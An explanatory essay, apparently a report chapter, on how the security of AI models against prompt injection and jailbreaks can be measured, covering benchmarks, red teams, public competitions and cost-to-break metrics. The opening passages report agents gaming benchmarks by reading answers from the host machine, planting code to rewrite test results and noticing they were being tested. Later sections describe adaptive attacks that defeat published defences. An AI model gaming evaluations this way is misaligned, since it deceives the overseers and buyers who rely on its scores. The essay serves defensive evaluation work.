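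Agents can also attack the test itself. Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical benchmark, BrokenBench, in which an agent must find flaws in programs that run inside isolated containers. The agent gains access to the software that manages the containers, uses it to read the answers on the host machine, and gets full marks without examining a single program. An agent that is good at breaking into systems will naturally find such shortcuts, so the evaluation environment has to be more secure than the programs the agent is supposed to break.

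There are real cases too. On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure information online, some agents worked out that they were taking a test after processing about 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and went looking for its specification. Abdelnabi and colleagues also describe a systematic audit, apparently the Berkeley study of eight agent benchmarks that the Berryville Institute cites. Agents rewrote the test results by planting code in configuration files, and read the files' version history to work out how the benchmark was built. They could exploit every task on some benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which are widely used to test programming and command-line work.

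The audit shows that agents could get high scores without doing the work. The auditors had instructed their agents to cheat, so the audit does not show that models on public leaderboards got their scores that way. The result is still a problem for buyers, who can't tell from a score alone whether a model did the work.

Some of the remedies look practical. Testers can plant canaries, which are hidden random values that an agent has no legitimate reason to read, and throw out the score of any agent that repeats one. They can record what the agent does during the test as well as its final answer. They can also run the test several times and report the worst result and the spread, instead of the single run or average that most benchmarks report. Abdelnabi and colleagues also want benchmarks to work like a consumer price index, with a basket of tasks that testers update as the threats change.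 This would keep the test relevant but make scores harder to compare over time. Statisticians who revise a price index can handle this by pricing the old and new baskets in the same month and joining the two series. Most security testers don't do anything similar now, but they could run both versions of a benchmark on the same models for a while.

Benchmarks that measure how models resist misuse and attack have similar weaknesses. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks for AI safety, a wider field that also covers bias and toxic language. It classed 170 (81%) as testing only risks that are already known and understood. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen risks. Fixed data was used in 89% of the benchmarks, 68% tested a single exchange with the model, and 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and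 failures. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they separated the levels.

Security tests are still worth running even if they cover only known attacks, because attackers use those attacks and a product that fails is certainly insecure. However, a pass is not evidence that the product can resist unknown attacks.

Yu and colleagues recommend weighting failures by how often the corresponding situations arise in real use. They calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose in use. The advice is sensible for accidents but can mislead for attacks, because an attacker who learns that a rare kind of message works will send it often.

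### Combining the scores

A buyer may want a single score that combines these figures. F5, a company that sells network and application security, ranks language models by a composite score, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI). The score reflects whether an attack succeeds, how severe the result is and how complex the attack has to be. F5 intends a higher score to mean a more secure model. Of the instruments in this section, CASI is the closest to what people mean by a security meter.

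A composite score that includes severity and complexity is better than a count of successful attacks. Suppose one assistant gives away the canteen menu in ten tests out of a hundred, and another gives away the payroll in one. The second has the lower attack success rate, but hardly any buyer would prefer it. To calculate the composite score, someone has to decide how much worse the payroll leak is. The second assistant still scores better if the payroll leak counts as five times worse, but the first does if it counts as fifty times worse. Testing the assistants can't determine the right weight, because it depends on what the buyer has to lose.

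An attack that takes great skill to invent may take little or no skill to copy once somebody has published it. A score that rates a model as more secure because only complicated attacks succeed against it will then overstate the model's security.

The same difficulty arises in combining settings. Three columns of the table give Anthropic's rates per attempt for coding, computer use and browsing. With equal weights, Sonnet 5 averages 1.2% and Opus 5 averages 1.6%, so Sonnet 5 looks more secure. If computer use gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each, Sonnet 5 averages 1.6% and Opus 5 averages 1.2%, so Opus 5 looks more secure. Either set of weights could be right, depending on how a company uses the models.

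Mythos 5 averages 10.3% with equal weights, nearly all of it from browsing. A company that wanted a model only for coding would reject Mythos 5 based on that average, even though it did slightly better than Opus 5 at coding. The average can also hide a weakness. A supplier whose model does badly in one setting can improve its composite score with small gains in the others, but attackers will target the weak setting. Reporting the worst result would often make more sense for security than reporting the mean, although the worst result depends heavily on which settings the testers included.

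An index can still be useful. Someone cutting a list of forty models down to five could reasonably start with CASI if it covers the kinds of attack they worry about. But CASI rates models, and the firm in the example is choosing between two products. To rank them, the firm would have to test both against the same attacks.

### What the rates are good for

The best argument for attack success rates is that they show progress when the test stays the same. When Anthropic ran the same attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic improved only the safeguards, keeping the same attacker and model (Opus 4.5), and the success rate fell from 7.6% to 1.4%. Each figure is based on more than 2,000 attempts, so chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. An engineer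 can find out from a test like this whether a new filter works, and would learn much less from a description of the company's procedures.

VentureBeat presented the breakdown of Opus 4.6's attack success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards as a measurable security metric for something that security teams had long treated as theoretical. That is fair if "metric" means one of several measures, each for a stated purpose. When a developer publishes an attack success rate of 78.6% in its own report, its customers can also act on it, for instance by keeping the model away from graphical interfaces when it handles sensitive data.

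Small differences are less reliable. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. With so few successes, that rise was probably due to chance rather than to the safeguard helping the attacker.

Progress against one attacker may not carry over to a stronger one, either. On the original computer-use test, without extended thinking, the attacker achieved 28.6% of its goals within 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 and 7.14% against Opus 4.6. The stronger attacker achieved 85.7% against both models. Opus 4.6 still did better on the first attempt, where the stronger attacker succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with 35.4% for Opus 4.5. That improvement would matter to a company whose attackers get only one attempt, but hardly at all if they can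 keep trying.

### The five requirements

Attack success rates are fairly valid measures when the attack goals match the harm the buyer fears and a program can check the outcome. A test that counts how often the contract reached the outside address measures something close to what the firm means by a breach, whereas one that counts how often the model did not refuse does not. Security-skill benchmarks don't measure resistance to attack at all. Abdelnabi and colleagues found no existing benchmark that tests both whether an agent is effective at security work and whether it is safe to deploy.

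Results are comparable within one test but seldom across tests. Even the IPI benchmark, which runs the same attacks on different companies' models, may not have tested them under the same conditions. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. The difference, if any, probably put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage, so it is unlikely to explain their lead over the models that Schneier listed. Anthropic also says that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable, because the contestants who supplied the attacks had practised on that model.

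The rates fail the requirement about adaptive attackers, because each describes only the attacker used in the test. Anthropic notes that its tests are harsher than real conditions in some ways. Its attacker can practise on the exact scenario and make many attempts, while a real one usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every try. But a real attacker may have an idea that Shade lacks, just as the stronger version of Shade had one that the weaker version lacked. The measured rate can therefore be too high or too low, and the figure doesn't show which. Spending limits for the attacker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest for checking the benchmarks themselves, would at least make the assumption about the attacker's resources explicit.

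An attack success rate does not stay accurate when the model or its tools change, but a firm can repeat an automated test after every update. A less obvious problem with durability is that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score close to the best possible result. Anthropic stopped reporting the ART benchmark in 2026, after its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The IPI benchmark replaced it and started a new series of results.

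Keeping the attacks secret stops a supplier from gaming a benchmark by training its model on them, but it can also stop the supplier from learning why the model did badly. On the ART benchmark, Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 21.7% after a hundred attempts with extended thinking and 14.8% without it, the reverse of the pattern in earlier Claude models. Anthropic could not find out why, because Gray Swan had withheld the scenarios and the model's responses.

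## What penetration tests and red teams can show

Instead of relying on the brochures, the firm could hire people to attack both e-mail assistants. If the attackers extracted a contract from either assistant, the firm would know for certain that a weakness exists, but it is much less clear what the firm would learn if they failed.

### Testing ordinary software

Suppose the firm first hires testers to attack the website where employees file expense claims. The two sides agree in writing which machines and accounts the testers may attack, what they must leave alone, and whom to phone if something breaks. The firm also decides whether the testers start with only the site's address, as an outsider would, or also get an employee's login or the source code. Extra access makes the test less realistic, but it usually helps testers find more flaws in the time they have, which is often only a week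 or two.

The testers map the site, test the places where it accepts input, and try to combine small mistakes into a serious one. One of them might change the claim number in a web address and find that the site displays a colleague's claim. They then write a report that the firm's engineers can act on. In its reports, Trail of Bits, a security firm that also tests AI systems, gives the severity and difficulty of each finding, a scenario in which an attacker exploits it, and code that reproduces it. To fix the expenses site, a programmer adds a check that the claim belongs to the person asking for it. The testers resend the request and the site refuses it. The programmer can then add that request to the tests that run before every new release.

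Penetration testing works better on networks than on programs written for one company. McGraw argued in *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, a 2006 column for the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, that this is because experts know how a network should look, with certain ports closed and certain programs up to date. A scanner can check for those things, but nobody has a similar checklist for a custom program. Testers may still find flaws in it, but a flaw deep in the design may have no obvious repair, and tests tend to come late in a project, when repairs cost the most. McGraw also asked whether it is good or bad to know two of the five ways into your system. Knowing two is surely better than knowing none, but the customer has no way of knowing that there are three more.

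### Testing an AI system

The scope needs more thought when the target is an AI system. According to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* (2025), most exercises cover a model in isolation. Such a test of the e-mail assistant would leave out the search, filters and outgoing requests, where most of the failures in EchoLeak occurred. OWASP AI Exchange recommends a conventional penetration test as well as attacks on the model. It also recommends running the model on examples with known answers, because a change in performance may be a sign that someone has tampered with the model or its training data.

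The choice of testers and the conditions they work under can change the result a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that matter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recommends telling human testers about every defence in the system. A firm that hides its filters from the testers may get a better report only because it has made their job harder.

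The main difference from attacking the expenses site is that an attack on a language model may fail now and succeed a minute later, because the model's responses vary. Yet *AVISE* (2026) cites a review which found that most tools for testing language models treat each run as an isolated event. Testers should send each attack many times and report how often it worked and on which version of the model.

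Repairs are different too, because there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The model's developer can retrain it, but the firm usually can only add a filter, change the assistant's instructions or take away some of its permissions. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested a change to the instructions, adding one paragraph that told the model to prefer its original task when later text contradicts it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 in 270 attempts. In a scenario about accepting scientific papers, they fell from 13 in 45 to none, but in one where the model had to protect a password, they stayed at 18 in 45. A buyer who heard only about the scientific papers scenario would think the problem solved. Even there, no successes in 45 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 6%.

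Randomness also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same, unchanged models, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials. So even if a repair does nothing, such an attack has about a one-in-three chance of failing when replayed once. The chance of it failing three times in a row is below 4%. For an attack that works only one time in ten, a tester would need 29 failures in a row to get the chance below 5%.

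Repairs outside the model avoid most of this trouble. For example, the firm can use an ordinary program to block the assistant from sending anything to outside addresses, and testers can check that block much as they checked the expenses site. That is a good reason to prefer such repairs where the firm can do without the lost function.

### The badness-ometer

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves only that this attack failed this time. McGraw calls a test with this limitation a "badness-ometer". *Software Security*, an excerpt from his 2006 book on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog, describes a dial that runs from "deep trouble" to "who knows" and never reaches "security". He was writing about automated tools that try a fixed set of attacks, and in a magazine column he hoped that everyone would buy one, get a shock, and start building security into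 their software from the beginning.

Nash (2006) defended human testers in *ddj*, a reply to the column on the Secure Coding mailing list. Nash accepted that they cannot try every attack, but argued that the really good ones keep up with the latest techniques and so cover the attacks that matter quite well. The objection is fair, since McGraw's harshest remarks apply more to a canned scanner than to a skilled person. But a tester's skill helps less when nobody has thought of that kind of weakness. In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) gives the example of Markup, a picture-cropping tool that Google released with a version of Android in 2018. It marked part of the picture as cropped but left the data in the file, so someone who had cropped out a credit card number could still have sent it. Researchers noticed this in 2023. A tester could have checked for it in minutes, but only after suspecting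 that cropping might not remove the data.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, concludes from the same asymmetry that new attacks can give experts a reason to add defences, but no observation can show that a defence was unnecessary. Suppose an expert says that a filter is *sufficient* for security, meaning that every system with the filter is secure. One successful attack on such a system refutes the claim. If the expert instead says that the filter is *necessary*, meaning that every system without it is insecure, refuting the claim would require finding a secure system without the filter, and no observation can establish that a system is secure.

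Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, thinks that this is how people ended up with so much advice about passwords. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the advice wrong. Anyone who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise as much random information as the first 1,362 decimal places of π. Herley also explains that even the modest claim that a measure improves security is hard to refute, because the measure may make no visible difference until something goes wrong, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.

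A red team's report contains both observations and claims of necessity. Other people can check the observation that the assistant sent out a contract, but no later test could disprove the claim that the firm must therefore install a particular filter. Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions in which a measure should make a visible difference. For instance, the testers could predict that an attacker who now succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts will succeed in fewer than five once the filter is on. The firm can check that prediction and stop paying for the filter if the prediction is wrong.

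Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reject the standard behind this argument, that a claim must be falsifiable. They were responding to several calls to make security research more scientific, including a later paper that Herley wrote with Paul van Oorschot. The standard comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and they regard it as outdated. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists reason from model examples and not from logical statements that an observation can overturn. Spring and colleagues would rather ask when evidence warrants a conclusion, and they think security researchers already practise a science.

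Their reply answers people who call security research unscientific, but Herley says he need not take a side on that. His practical complaint still holds, because a firm that can never learn which measures are useless will keep paying for them. The reply is more useful against readers of Herley who might treat all evidence short of proof as worthless. If a hundred experts attack an assistant and fail, they have not proved that it is secure, but the firm would be foolish to ignore the result.

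### What 6,000 failures are worth

The limit of 3/*n* after *n* failures, also called the rule of three, applies when the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success. The probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

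The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI. It takes 299 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 1%. The limit for 6,000 clean trials is 0.05%, which still allows 500 successful attacks in a million attempts.

Kaur thinks that critics undervalue clean results. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. A test of 520 prompts without a failure is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, because at 1% the tester should expect about five. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so a buyer can learn very little about rare failures from a test of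 this size.

Kaur's calculation requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. Fernando Irarrázaval's public challenge, in which nobody got his e-mail assistant to leak a secret, met neither requirement. Willison (2026) reported in June, in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, that the assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions about what it must never do in response to an e-mail. The 6,000 attempts cost $500 in model usage and led Google to suspend an account for receiving too much mail.

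The 2,000 or so participants made about three attempts each. If each person tried variations on one idea, the number of independent trials was closer to 2,000, and the limit rises to 0.15%, or 1,500 successes in a million attempts. If many of them copied the same well-known tricks, the limit is higher still.

A more serious problem is that a real attacker doesn't pick messages at random from those volunteers send. Suppose a technique always works, but only one volunteer message in 100,000 uses it. The chance that none of the 6,000 messages uses it is then 94%. The limit of 0.05% would be correct for volunteers' messages, whose true success rate is 0.001%, but an attacker who knew the technique would succeed every time. Adding more volunteers of the same sort would raise the chance of finding the technique only slowly, and the firm can't work out how many it needs without knowing how rare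 the technique is.

The set-up also gave attackers little chance to learn. In *HackMyClaw* (hentrep, 2026), a discussion thread from the start of the challenge, the organiser explained that he had told the assistant not to reply without his approval, because replying to everyone would cost too much. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) later wrote that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 e-mails with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. He also thought the model's strength probably explained the result, and wanted to try weaker models.

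The assistant may also have been unusually wary. When it did reply to someone who had sent a screenshot, it said that congratulating it on its popularity could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. An assistant that suspicious might perform worse in an office, where most compliments are harmless and the firm needs it to act on the mail it receives.

### Attackers who learn

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by learning from earlier attempts, using Security Arena, a benchmark in which one language model attacks another. Each battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends when an attack succeeds. The attacking model sees its earlier attempts and the responses to them, while the defending model starts afresh in every round, as an assistant might with each new e-mail. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in 21 scenarios, in a total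 of 945 battles.

In the first round, attacks never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4, and succeeded against Gemini in 1.0% of battles. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded against Opus in 7.9% of battles, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%. A tester who stopped after one round would have missed that Opus and GPT-5.4 were vulnerable. The rates were still rising at the end, so a longer test would probably have produced higher ones.

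Repetition could account for part of the increase, since a constant 0.55% chance per round adds up to 7.9% over 15 rounds. To separate repetition from learning, Jain and colleagues ran a control experiment on three scenarios. An attacking model with 15 attempts and no memory of them succeeded in none of 36 battles, while one that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36. From the 36 failures alone, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the success rate at about 8%, well below the 36% that the attacker achieved with memory. Memory also helped the defence in another control experiment, where the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could remember earlier rounds.

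Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, similarly attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their designers had mostly tested these defences on fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack method to suit each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. The attack program generated inputs, tested them and used the results to improve them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

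Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. One that trains the model to resist injected instructions allowed 2% of attacks in a standard test and 96% of the adaptive ones. For two that rely on the wording and layout of the prompt, the failure rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The most resistant of the four filters still failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Automated attackers have improved since the study came out in October 2025, but a firm that relied only on automated search at that time would have missed much of what people could find.

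These results show that the original tests provided almost no evidence that the 12 defences could stop a capable attacker. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that testers should therefore try as hard as they can to break the defence. The results don't mean that a product with one of these defences will leak nine times out of ten. The attackers sometimes had help that an outsider would lack, such as a filter's confidence score after each attempt, and the study tested whether each defence could fail at all, regardless of the effort required. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

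The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on who made it. Kaur gives the example of a red team that would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. Its failure is nine times as likely with a strong system as with a weak one, and two such failures, if independent, would be very good evidence of strength. If a team breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure is equally likely with either and gives the customer no evidence. The fixed attack lists had the opposite fault, because they failed against nearly everything. A firm could estimate a team's success rate against weak systems by planting a few flaws for it to find. The rate against strong systems is harder to estimate, because the firm would need a system it already knew to be strong, and Herley argues that nobody can observe that a system is strong.

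### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Public competitions can recruit many more attackers than a firm could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Only about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded (more than 62,000), but participants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation on the competition's list.

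The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran covered only indirect prompt injection. It offered $40,000 in prizes and had 41 scenarios, in which AI agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled part of one e-mail, file or web page that the agent would read, saw the conversation up to that point, and knew which harmful action to trigger but not which of the 13 models they were attacking. To succeed, an attack had to trigger the action and usually keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the answer.

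After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of working attacks.

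A small red team could easily have missed all this. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, a team that makes 100 independent attempts has a 61% chance of finding nothing, and it needs about 600 attempts to cut that chance to 5%.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to an attack in a single exchange, since a real attacker would rarely know as much about the conversation as the participants did. That seems too strong, because the rates are averages over everyone who took part, including people with little experience. One participant submitted a whole family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who started with that family would probably have done far better than the average. If that participant had not taken part, the others might have produced almost the same success rates without revealing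 the most general weakness found in the competition. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments, partly because participants spread their efforts unevenly.

### What a red team delivers

The best reason to hire a red team is that it can find weaknesses the owner did not know about. A few good attackers can matter more than many attempts. In Security Arena, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them found alone, although they also had three times as many battles. A firm with a fixed budget might therefore do better hiring two teams with different habits than one team for twice as long.

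Individual findings are often more useful than the overall rate because they can show a firm which precautions to take. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results in Security Arena, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But in a larger repeat of the password scenario, Opus revealed the secret in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In the scenario about scientific papers, attackers used forged authority to mislead Gemini in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. A firm that knows this can deny Opus access to passwords, or stop Gemini from approving anything based on an incoming message.

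Red teams can also check a supplier's claims about its defences, as Nasr and colleagues did. CSET suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards, so the customer can see what the safeguards add. This would help the firm whose supplier's assistant blocked 99% of attacks. If the same attacks fail 99% of the time with the safeguards off, the safeguards have contributed nothing to the figure.

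Owners can learn more from each successful attack if they also ask why their earlier tests missed it. Böhme thinks that security tools will always miss some flaws, and that we must assume any sufficiently large program has exploitable ones. He recommends repairing both the program and the method that should have protected it, then looking for the next break. He opens with a hacking contest in which one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari. Google's red team, one of the most respected in the world, had not prevented this. The browser makers fixed the flaws, and Paul's attacks also gave them a chance to improve their search methods.

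Successful attacks are also worth keeping as regression tests, which engineers rerun after every change to check that old weaknesses have not returned. Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 attacks from the competition and ran them against 15 models, two of which had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that Google had made progress against such attacks.

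Regression test results depend heavily on which attacks were saved. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. If a supplier built its regression tests from attacks on a weak model, a stronger model could pass them all and still be vulnerable to the attacks that a skilled person would try first.

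## Measuring security by the cost of breaking it

A red team's report would be more useful to the firm if it stated how much work each successful attack took. An assistant that leaks a contract after ten minutes of attack is less secure than one that leaks it after three weeks. Several researchers have proposed rating systems by the resources an attacker needs to break them. This is the hardest proposed security meter for the Berryville Institute to dismiss, because it allows for attackers who choose where to attack and doesn't require any system to be unbreakable.

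### Effort instead of time

Reliability engineers measure a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues asked whether security could have a similar measure. Official ratings at the time, such as the levels in the US government's Orange Book, depended on the safeguards designed into a system. A higher level did not guarantee that the system would resist attack better in use.

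Time is the wrong scale for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced it with the attacker's effort, which covers money, hours, skill and experience. Effort can include practice on another copy of the system, or a bribe to an employee, which takes hardly any time at all. If *E* is the effort an attacker spends up to the next breach, the system's security function is

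R(e) = P(E > e)

R(*e*) is the probability that the system survives an attack of effort *e*. If R(40 hours) is 0.9 for an e-mail assistant, an attacker who works on it for 40 hours has a 10% chance of getting in.

In the simplest case, the chance of success in the next hour never changes. Then R(e) = exp(−λe) and the average effort to a breach is 1/λ, so λ alone describes the system's security. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks are so simple. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which lowers their chance of success over time, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. These effects might cancel out, but only experiments could show whether they do.

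The simple case also implies that a thousand people who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. This looks wrong for AI, because the attackers in Jain and colleagues' control experiment succeeded only when they could remember their earlier attempts.

To give the firm a number, this method needs a unit of effort and many observed breaches. The unit is a serious difficulty, because an expert can achieve far more in an hour than a beginner. The firm must also estimate how much effort attackers will put in over a year, which depends on the value of its contracts rather than on the assistant. Littlewood and colleagues admitted that they were far from being able to assign numbers to particular systems. Two years later, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, described two experiments on the problems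 of measuring effort and reward.

### The price of a working attack

The effort needed to break a system can be measured in money, which reflects skill because experts charge more than beginners. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He proposes finding this cost by offering rewards for vulnerabilities.

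Suppose the first supplier offers $5,000 for a working attack on the second supplier's assistant, and somebody sells it one. A criminal could presumably have bought the same attack at that price, so the rival assistant costs at most $5,000 to break. The first supplier then offers $20,000 for every new flaw in its own assistant and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone able to find another flaw for less than $20,000 would have a reason to find and report it, so the supplier can claim that its assistant costs at least that much to break. A trusted third party confirms the purchase of the attack, so the supplier needn't reveal the flaw to its rival. The scheme is attractive partly because it doesn't need the rival's agreement.

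The upper limit is solid, because somebody has sold a working attack. The lower limit requires that skilled people hear about the reward and prefer it to other buyers, and that the reports eventually stop. With language models they may not stop. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successful attacks kept coming, and the prize money worked out at less than $5 for each. (The participants may also have wanted the practice or the prestige, so this understates what their work was worth.)

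Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. If researchers keep quiet for that reason, a month without reports is no evidence that a model has become expensive to break.

### Bits of security

Cryptographers already measure security by how much computation an attack takes. A scheme has *n* bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ operations. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand.

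This measure works in cryptography because the attacker's goal and the threat model are both precise, and because experts spend years publishing attacks. The goal might be to recover a secret key or forge a signature. Cryptographers who study ciphers usually assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and can have any text encrypted under the unknown key. The published attacks, often on deliberately weakened versions, show how close anyone has come to breaking the full version.

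The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects most internet traffic, has been under such attack since 2001. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. This reduces that version's security by eight to ten bits. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the attack still takes 2⁸⁹ operations and requires the attacker to first obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen texts. That margin is large enough that a loss of ten bits doesn't require replacing the cipher.

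An e-mail assistant has none of these advantages. "Leak something confidential" is a vague goal, the attacker can write anything, and the supplier will probably replace the model before experts have studied it for a year. Even in cryptography, the measurement covers only the algorithm. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had earlier found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, where programmers had implemented the algorithms incorrectly. If an assistant encrypts its connections with AES, the measurement therefore covers the AES algorithm but not the rest of the assistant.

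### What happened to HAWK

The number of bits also depends on what attackers have thought of so far. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to be safe even from quantum computers. It was a candidate in a NIST selection process and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, with usage costs of about $100,000, while working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

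For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. The designers could restore the original strength by doubling the size of the keys, but that would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main selling point.

HAWK itself did not change that July. It had always been that weak, and the published figure had been too high because nobody had found the better attack. Green stresses that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. He thinks that too few people have studied even the older problems behind public-key cryptography, such as RSA, to be certain that no good attacks remain. (Security proofs don't remove this doubt, since they usually assume that some such problem is hard.)

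A security figure in bits is an upper limit on the computation needed to break a system. It becomes a good estimate only when many capable people have tried to lower it, as they have with AES.

### Hours and dollars to a jailbreak

For AI models, the closest equivalent to a count of bits has been the time experts need to find a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The testers eventually broke every system, but the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

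The figures show that developers can make models much harder to jailbreak, and that they have done most to protect against the dangers that worry them most. An attack success rate of 100% would have hidden both findings. Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment rather than to more intelligent models, because capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance.

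A single measured time is weak evidence, though. In the simplest case, where the chance of success per hour is constant, a team that takes 7 hours to break a model gives a 95% confidence interval for the true average time of about 2 to 276 hours. If two models are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). A rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, a factor of 42, would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, so that improvement is probably real. But a rise from 5 hours to 7 would happen by luck 42% of the time.

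Hours of expert work are also the wrong unit for automated attacks, whose cost is mostly the price of computing. In February 2026 the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which its *Updates on AISI's work* describes as an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks (ones that work for many different forbidden requests) against the best-defended systems.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by the cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested them all under identical conditions. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and as little as $24 in Grok's weakest domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

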